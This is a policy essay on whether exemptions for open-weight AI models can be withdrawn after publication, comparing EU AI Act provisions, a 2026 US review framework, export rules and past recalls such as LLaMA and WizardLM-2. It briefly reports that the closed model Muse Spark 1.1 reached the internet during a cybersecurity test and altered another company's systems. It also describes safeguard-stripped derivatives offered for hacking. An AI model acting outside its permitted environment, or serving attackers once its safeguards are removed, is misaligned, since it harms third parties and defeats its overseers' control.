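# Can a Regulatory Exemption Be Withdrawn After Model Weights Are Public?

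## What open weights, exemptions and withdrawal mean

In August 2026 the US government excluded open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, from its new voluntary review of advanced models before release. Within ten days, PYMNTS relayed a report that the White House was preparing to also cover open-weight models that reached the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at the time (*White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026).

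An exemption frees a class of developers or models from a duty that would otherwise apply. Some exemptions for open models come with an understanding that the government will reconsider them later. How much it can then withdraw depends on what it wants to withdraw, because a developer that publishes a model gives up control over the copies, and changing the law does not restore that control.

### Weights, and who holds them

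The weights of an AI model like those behind today's chatbots are the numbers that control its output (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). There are often many billions of them, and training adjusts them step by step until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples so that it does a particular job better or drops a habit its developer gave it.

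People often call downloadable models "open source", but most are only open-weight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. A model is open-weight once its weights are published, and that publication is what matters for withdrawing an exemption.

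The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Every request passes through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user, tighten a safeguard for everyone overnight or switch the model off.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to do the last of these on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department told it that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for all customers. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks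 of Open-Weight Models* that it did so because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding but complied. A single letter to the company was enough to remove a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same letter could have shut down Anthropic's service and its download page, but people who had already downloaded the weights would have kept using them. The publisher of an open model does not know everyone who has the weights and cannot see how they use them. If it finds a flaw, it can post a corrected version, but this helps only those who install it. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, concedes that the original developer cannot control weights after release.

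A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique known as distillation. But the closed model's developer can still find the competitor's account and block it.

### Why lawmakers exempt open models

Much of the case for leniency rests on what outsiders can do with weights that they cannot do through an API. Some research into how models work internally and how to make them behave safely needs direct access to the parameters. Auditors can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour without the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues list these benefits but add that an open-weight model is only partly transparent, because nobody can repeat the training from the start without the training data and code.

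The other large argument is about competition. A start-up or a university that could never afford to train a large model can adapt one that someone else has published. The Nvidia letter, signed by 25 companies and organisations including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face (a website where developers post models for download), also stresses that customers who run a model themselves do not depend on a single supplier and keep control of their data. The signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, and Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models. But the point about resources does not depend on them. An essay in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, argues that most of the world's governments, universities and public-interest bodies will build on open models because they cannot build frontier models of their own. A duty that costs a large company a few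 salaries may also stop a small developer from publishing at all.

Some duties also fit open models badly. Another Just Security essay, on export controls, argues that "know your customer" rules, which require a company to verify who uses its product, can work for a hosted service but would end free downloading. Tech Brew guesses that the American exemption exists partly because a safety review means little if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. It suspects that a stronger motive was to encourage American companies to publish open models that compete with China's.

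MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts the case for competition but rejects the exemption. He thinks the benefits of open models justify allowing them but not excusing them from testing. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip the tests that version 1.1 had to take just because its weights will be public.

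He is less convincing when he answers the point about stripped safeguards by saying that users can remove them from closed models too. They can, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews the experiments, concludes that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public, and irreversible. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards as part of a review and measure what the model will do without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends roughly this for open models, judging the worst case by the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

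So the argument from bad fit holds for duties that assume continuing control, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a faulty version, but not for tests before release. Until publication, the developer of an open model has as much control as the developer of a closed one, but it loses that control once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that the warning levels in pre-release tests should be set more cautiously for open models than for closed ones.

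### Why some exemptions are provisional

Lawmakers who think the benefits are real and the dangers still small can compromise by exempting open models for now. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, took this position in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency's report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and it advised the government to build its capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

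The compromise depends on open models being less capable than closed ones. The best open models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the Singapore Consensus. When the American exemption became known, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the top US products. As long as that is so, an attacker who wants the strongest tool will choose a closed model. The Singapore Consensus also doubts that one policy suits every model. Publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power. An exemption that is right for this year's models can therefore be wrong for next year's.

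A provisional exemption is one that regulators say they will reconsider on a given date, after a given event or once models reach some level of capability. The condition that prompts the reconsideration is its trigger. If the text also fixes what happens next, the exemption is close to an if-then commitment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a rule that ties specified actions to conditions set in advance. Many provisional exemptions are looser. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American officials told companies that the government was considering adding open models to the review, but this did not commit it to a trigger.

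### Five targets of withdrawal

"Withdrawing the exemption" can mean several quite different acts. They differ in who has to obey, and it helps to keep five targets apart:

1. The right to publish the next model. The government makes a developer pass a test, obtain a licence or wait before releasing weights, or forbids the release.
2. The developer's duties for a model it has already published, such as assessing its risks, reporting incidents, correcting faults or paying for damage.
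3. Hosting and distribution, which covers websites that offer the weights for download and cloud companies that run the model for others.
4. Commercial or public use, for instance by a bank, a software company or a government agency.
5. Possession of a copy, whatever the holder does with it.

Strictly speaking, only the first two kinds of measure undo an exemption for developers. The exemption freed developers from a duty that websites, users and owners of copies mostly never had, so a government that wants to regulate those groups has to write a new prohibition. Public debate often conflates these measures. MacCarthy complains that the industry campaign against banning open models also won them an exemption from testing. The American government kept the two matters separate, at least formally. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one interviewee described the review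 as a mechanism for cooperation before release, and limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement. A commentary in Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would be a measure of the third kind.

An invented case shows how widely the results can differ. An American company publishes the weights of a model named Heron in January, under an exemption for open models. By September, 60,000 people have downloaded it, and others have posted several hundred modified versions. New tests then show that Heron can break into ordinary company networks with little human help. The government ends the exemption and acts against all five targets at once.

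Withdrawing an exemption works best on the developer's next model. Heron 2 exists only on the company's own computers, and regulators can find and fine the company, which has a lot to lose. The company therefore submits Heron 2 for review and waits, though a rival in another country may not have to.

The government gets about half of what it wants from the duties for the first Heron. The company can write the risk assessment it skipped in January, pass on reports of misuse that reach it and post a corrected version, but no order can make the company correct 60,000 copies on other people's machines.

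The results for hosting are also mixed. The large American download sites delete Heron within days, and the big cloud companies stop offering it. MacCarthy considers this step important because anyone who wants a dangerous model must get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on somebody's servers, and American law applies to the main platforms and server providers. But a site abroad keeps its copy online, and the cloud companies have trouble recognising Heron when a customer has renamed it and uploaded it privately.

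Banks and hospitals stop using Heron because their auditors and insurers would notice if they continued, but a gang that extorts money from hacked companies keeps using it. The government can make possession a crime and prosecute the few people it happens to catch, but it has no way to find the rest.

Whether that counts as success depends on where the danger comes from. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models with laws against guns and child pornography, which do a great deal of good by driving the trade underground, even though some people break them. The comparison works if the harm grows with the number of people who have easy access to Heron, as it would with fraud or harassment. It works much less well if the harm comes from a handful of capable attackers who each need only one copy, as with the break-ins that worried the government in this example.

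### Forward-looking and backward-looking withdrawal

Besides choosing among the five targets, a government must choose which models the change applies to. Forward-looking withdrawal ends the exemption only for models not yet published, and it leaves Heron under the old rule, a practice lawyers call grandfathering. Backward-looking withdrawal ends the exemption for Heron too. The first target can only be forward-looking, since nobody can refuse permission for something that has already happened. The other four can be either. For example, a law might let websites host future models only if they have passed a review, or it might order websites to delete models they have carried for years.

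The American framework of August 2026 applies mostly to future releases. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the unpublished text contains an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. If officials add open models to the review and keep that statement, the change will apply only to models released afterward.

Modified versions are hard to classify as old or new. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the old Heron in October, a month after the exemption ended, and posts the result. The publication and publisher are new, but nearly all of the model's abilities come from the old Heron, which the rule does not cover. If the rule counts the modified version as new, the hobbyist must run tests they cannot afford, but if it counts as old, anyone can keep improving Heron and publishing the improvements under an exemption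 that has officially ended.

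## The exemptions in force in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act exempts open models from a few paperwork requirements, and the White House excludes them from a voluntary review. Neither exemption spares developers much today, but the wording determines who can end each one and whether ending it would apply to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Europe's exemption for open-source systems

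The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. The weights of a model like Heron are not yet a system. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for models, says in its Q&A on the act that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk (used in recruitment or law enforcement, for example), engage in a prohibited practice such as social scoring, or have to meet transparency duties, as chatbots do. In *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, Osborne (2025) quotes this provision and points out that it exempts only minimal-risk systems, which have no duties under the act in the first place.

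Lawmakers can shrink this exemption without editing it. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and new categories of prohibited AI, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An open-source system that falls into one of the new categories loses its exemption automatically, because Article 2(12) refers to the list of prohibitions.

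### Europe's exemption for open models

The amendments did not change Article 53(2), the provision that matters for Heron. The European Commission's text of *Article 53*, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, marks no change to it.

Article 53 gives four duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. The provider must write technical documentation that regulators can request, write separate documentation for companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Article 54(6) also exempts open-model developers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

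The European Commission explains the exemption in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Open models help research and growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the waived documents would contain. But these disclosures reveal little about the training data, so the copyright duties still apply.

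Ending this exemption would therefore require an ordinary developer to write some documents and pay a representative. It would not add safety tests, because the act requires those only for the most capable models, open or closed. The representative may matter more than the documents, because *Article 54* lets the EU's AI Office raise any compliance question with the representative instead of the developer. A laboratory in China or the US that publishes an exempt model does not have to appoint anyone in Europe to answer the Commission's letters, which will make things harder for the Commission if it later wants something from the laboratory.

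For the exemption to apply, the Commission requires both open weights and a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that make companies with very many users negotiate separate terms. A developer also does not qualify if it offers the model only on its own website and earns money there from advertisements. A developer may sell optional support, and its licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

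The developer may also verify users before they download the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. So a company could keep the exemption while recording the first people to download the weights. That list would quickly become incomplete, because the licence must let those people pass on copies.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can amend or withdraw them. It can therefore narrow the exemption in borderline cases by changing its reading of "free and open-source", without new legislation.

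### How a model loses the European exemption

An open model loses the exemption once it counts as a model "with systemic risk". Under the act, this term covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and others that the Commission judges to be equivalent.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, lawmakers added a simpler test. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 25 models above that line in February 2025, according to Osborne. The Commission generally treats a model that can generate text, speech, images or video as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The exemption for models therefore matters mainly between those two figures,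 a hundredfold range in training computation.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification can be due before training ends, because companies reserve computing power well in advance. The developer may argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. If the Commission is persuaded, the classification ends and no longer bars the model from the exemption. The Commission can reverse that decision when the facts change substantially.

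The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The Commission's explanation of the rules lists criteria it can use, including the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

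The AI Act normally changes only through the full legislative process, but the Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary rule that the European Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to pass. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

This power can enlarge the exemption as well as reduce it. The Commission interprets "most advanced" as a standard that will change as capabilities increase. If it raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because many new models had passed the lower figure, an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated the model, its developer could then claim the exemption, even though the model's ability to break into networks had not changed.

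### Models that Europeans have already downloaded

The EU's exemption for older general-purpose models is temporary. The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission does not require these developers to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible for actions already taken, or if recovering the information would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such gaps.

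An open model can also lose the exemption after publication. Suppose Heron's training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer published it in January under the exemption. In September, the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, which must then write the documents the exemption had let it skip and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It must also meet the duties Osborne sets out for models with systemic risk, which are testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks.

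In September the company can still produce the documents, run the tests and file the incident reports, but protecting the weights from theft is pointless by then. The withdrawal is backward-looking, though it affects the company's paperwork more than the copies of the weights.

A hobbyist who fine-tunes the old Heron and posts the result in October would probably not become the provider of a new model. According to the Commission, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron that would be about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a hobbyist could use.

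A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards normally has no duties as a model provider, because doing so takes very little computation. The original company's duties do not clearly cover the new version, since the Commission counts later development as part of the same model only when the original developer does it or commissions it. The Commission admits that few modifications may now meet the one-third test. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model, but the hobbyist would have little warning.

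### What "recall" could mean for a file

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able under *Article 93* to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 53(2) doesn't protect open models from these measures, because it lifts only the documentation duties.

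The Commission is unlikely to begin with a recall. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says it prefers to start with technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

The word "recall" comes from product law, where a manufacturer asks customers to return a faulty product. Article 3 of the act defines it for AI systems as a measure that aims to get the system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. Withdrawal means stopping any further supply of the system. The act has no separate definition for models, and the recall definition fits a downloadable file badly. A user who sends the Heron file back still has a copy, and the company cannot disable it.

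A developer could take down its own download page, close its hosted service, ask other websites to delete their copies, write to every customer it knows of, and publish a notice asking everybody else to delete the model. Because the definition of a recall depends on a measure's aim, a developer that took these steps might reasonably claim to have carried out a recall even while most copies kept running.

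Companies that recall a product can sometimes use their contract with the buyer to help carry out the recall. The exemption makes this harder, because to qualify, the developer must have promised in the licence not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model, apart from proportionate safety terms and requirements such as giving credit. A developer that kept the right to cancel everyone's licence could comply with a recall more easily, but it would probably never have been exempt.

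Article 93 also applies only to providers. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is the provider. To get Heron removed from a site like Hugging Face, the Commission would have to use another law or ask the site to remove it voluntarily.

### From American advice to an American review

The US government considered a provisional approach before it had an exemption. In 2024, responding to a request in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open weights without restricting them yet. It wanted the government to evaluate the evidence against thresholds and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to some models.

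This was only advice and exempted nobody from any rule. The agency did not set a date or a numerical threshold for restrictions to begin. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Days earlier, the outgoing administration had exempted published weights from the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation that the new administration dropped in May. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged developers to release open models.

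Trump took up the testing of advanced models again in an executive order that, according to Mitchell, he signed on June 3, 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on tests that may be classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

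The US exemption for open models is in the framework that the White House showed to selected companies on August 4. Axios reported, citing people briefed on it, that officials defined a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Open models are exempt because they fall outside that definition. European lawyers can argue about whether a licence is free enough to qualify for the EU exemption, but no public text shows what the White House means by "open".

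Under the definition, whether a model is covered also depends on what its developer says it plans to do, because the review takes place before release, when every model is still closed. A company might offer a model through its own service in March and publish the weights in June. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

The exemption spares them a voluntary submission to the government up to 30 days before release. Axios reported that the company's employees would meanwhile have limited access to the model, and that the company would have to keep it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. The submission may not be entirely voluntary in practice. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays the view of some in the industry that releasing a model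 without the review is risky. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the arrangement to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". If that is right, the exemption is valuable. But some open developers told Nolan that it could hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

No published condition ends the American exemption. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities leap forward. WIRED reported on August 12 that the White House would add open models once they reached the frontier, but officials had not defined "state-of-the-art" even for closed models.

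As far as outsiders could tell, this was still the position in December 2026. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework remained unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), published the day before, described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it released, and noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Mitchell reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had filed a freedom of information request for the text. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). The public could not check whether officials had already added open models or dropped the statement protecting released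 ones.

Even if that statement holds, it limits only the framework. Officials can still use export controls or procurement rules against a published model, and Axios reported that they were considering such measures for Chinese models.

State laws in California and New York, by contrast, have no exemption for open models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Under the act, a company "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Under both this act and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, small developers are exempt from most duties because of their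 size, but a large company has the same duties before release whether or not it publishes its weights.

The three exemptions compare as follows:

| | EU: open-source systems, Article 2(12) | EU: open models, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | US: August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is spared | Anyone releasing a system under a free and open-source licence | Developers of general-purpose models with a free licence and public weights, architecture and usage information | Developers of open models, with no public definition of "open" |
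| From which duties | The whole act, though in practice only where it imposes no duties | Two sets of documentation, and an EU representative for foreign developers | A voluntary review up to 30 days before release |
| What ends it | High-risk use, a prohibited practice or a transparency duty | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | No published condition; press reports point to open models reaching the frontier |
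| Who decides | EU lawmakers, who write the lists of high-risk uses and prohibitions; the Commission can adapt the high-risk list | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | The White House for the definition; the NSA director for individual models |
| Models or systems already published | Prohibitions apply whatever the release date; high-risk rules mostly reach older systems only after a significant modification | Models from before August 2025 must comply by August 2027; a later designation also covers published models | Reportedly, nothing in the framework restricts an open model after release |

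## What can and cannot be undone once weights are published

When the European Commission asks a developer to recall an open model, the developer controls one of thousands of copies. The effect of the request depends on where the other copies are and whether the people who hold them still need anything from a company or a government.

### How a published model spreads

Z.AI published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on September 4, 2026. Within a month people had downloaded them 410,100 times, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models.

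Download counts are a poor guide to how many people hold a model. A company's servers may fetch the same file every time they start. Users downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that compares the meaning of sentences, 1.55 billion times in seven months, yet only 5,156 people had "liked" it on Hugging Face (news.baeke.info, 2026, summarising a Hugging Face report). The count also misses copies that people pass to each other directly. Nobody, including Z.AI, knows how many copies of GLM-5.3 exist.

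Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of open models. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, reports that by August 2026 Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. It puts the total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, at more than 3 billion.

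Many people who download a model also modify it and publish the result. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer of 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November the count was more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reporting Hugging Face's autumn figures. Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000 in August, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

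The two probably count differently. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, identifies derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the parent model. It leaves out versions with five downloads or fewer and those that only repackage a model for home computers. It also misses any model whose uploader left the label blank, as would a regulator who relied on the label to find every descendant of Heron.

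Most of these versions are rarely downloaded, though. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese account of the summer report. A website could cut off most casual users by removing a few popular versions, even if it missed thousands of obscure ones.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models and distinguishes four kinds of descendant, which pose different problems for a recall. A fine-tuned model is complete and works without the original. A quantized model is a compressed copy that stores each weight with less precision. One compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B takes up 12 gigabytes instead of 56, small enough for a good gaming computer. An adapter is a small file that contains only the changes,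 so it is useless without the original. A merged model combines the weights of several parents, so it can contain part of a withdrawn model. Descendants also have their own descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original.

A website can automatically recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. But any change to the file, even compression, changes the checksum. The website then has to rely on the uploader's description or test the model.

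Copies can also circulate without a central website. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a mirror of Hugging Face that uses torrents, which let people download a file from each other's computers. The site lists more than 669,000 eligible models and promises links that "can never be taken down". But only one to nine computers were offering a copy of each popular model on its front page, and only one was offering DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte download. If Hugging Face deleted that model and the one volunteer switched off the computer, the link would stop working. The mirror also accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face. It is much less permanent than advertised, although the threat of a deletion would probably bring in more volunteers.

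### Attempts at recall

The first large test of whether released weights can be withdrawn came from a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. After Meta sent a copyright notice, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script for downloading the files, but the torrent kept working. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June to complain about the leak, and in July the company published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

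Microsoft had a better start than Meta when it recalled a model in April 2024, because it had published the model itself only hours earlier. Its researchers released WizardLM-2, then took it down and apologised, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and were reposting them. They had a good argument that this was legal, since Microsoft had published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share the work. Microsoft had therefore given away most of its rights, while Meta had kept its copyright and still failed to recall its model. Months later OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models on many companies' computers, was still offering WizardLM-2.

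A government can have more success against a service than against published weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and in the same week DeepSeek's chatbot app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The order did not remove the weights of R1, the model behind the app, from Hugging Face, so Italians could still run the model themselves or use it through another company. This did not make the order a failure, because the authority was concerned with privacy.

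In the most recent case, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 in early October 2026. The uploader had stripped the model's safeguards and openly marketed it for hacking, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. GLM-5.3 had come out on September 4, so the modified version had been online for about a month at most.

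In November the same uploader still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other uploaders were offering similar models, and one claimed to have tested its version by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others. It removed that single file quickly but left up the original model and its closest variants.

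### Duties on the developer

The developer is the easiest party to find. It can still write documentation and report incidents, but it learns little about what happens to the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists the measures that stop working when users run a model themselves, including request limits, watermarks (hidden marks in the output) and monitoring. Without them, attacks are hard to trace to a particular model, so a developer's incident reports will contain mostly what police, researchers and victims tell it.

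Documentation can help the people an attacker would target. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attack code for known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. A browser company that reads such a result knows which repairs to hurry, and a hospital knows that it can no longer leave old software in place. A duty to test a published model can therefore reduce the harm the model does, even though copies remain in circulation.

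A government might also order the developer to stop publishing updates. This would slow the official line of models, but other people would keep building on the models already released. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning. An order against updates would also block corrections, so it makes sense to stop the developer from adding capabilities but not from repairing faults.

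### Hosting sites

Hugging Face alone can make a model much harder to find, because so many people get their models there. It hosts about 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies rely on it. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying the site for $12.9 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that it would remain open to everyone (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). The government would therefore be dealing with Nvidia, a large American company that depends on it for export licences and that published the July letter defending open models.

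Removing published weights mostly affects people with little skill or patience. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but said this was different from offering everybody a model with the safeguards already stripped.

Deciding what to remove is harder. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having no safeguards. Some people use such models for research or fiction, and the site's policy depends on what a model was designed for. The model it removed in October was an easy case because the uploader had put its purpose in the name. If hosts judge models by their names, uploaders will learn to choose less revealing ones. A rule based on tested ability would be harder to evade, but someone would have to pay to test thousands of models, most of which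 nobody uses.

Foreign sites such as ModelScope could ignore a hosting ban, and in the US it would face free-speech objections.

### Cloud companies, chips and the November 2026 rule

Cloud companies offer popular models as ready-made services, and they also rent out computers on which customers can install whatever they like. Removing Heron from the ready-made services takes an afternoon. This affects more people than removing a small model would, because few can run a very large model at home. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of historical downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. The most capable open models are usually large, so many of their users depend on somebody else's machines.

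Renting out computers is harder to police because a customer can rename a model before installing it. Governments have so far found it easier to control who gets the computers.

On November 19, 2026, the US put into effect a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, wanted to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by renting the same chips in another country (BIS, 2026). This had been legal because BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule keeps that position but narrows it.

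An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among several small sites.

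This is a lot of computing for someone who only wants to run a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just about hold DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A Chinese company could rent enough chips to run about 75 copies of it before the rule applied. The rule can slow the training of a new frontier model or limit a service with many customers, but it does nothing about a gang that runs one copy of Heron. Even a gang based in a country under a US arms embargo would rent far too little computing to reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't depend on which model a customer runs.

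The rule is more instructive about withdrawing permission that a government has already given. Data centres abroad already have American chips, and some have been serving Chinese customers under the old reading. These operators must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The US cannot take the chips back, but it can threaten to withhold future ones, which data centres need to stay in business. A similar threat would not work on someone who has downloaded a model, because they need nothing further from the US government or the developer. Even for chips, Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

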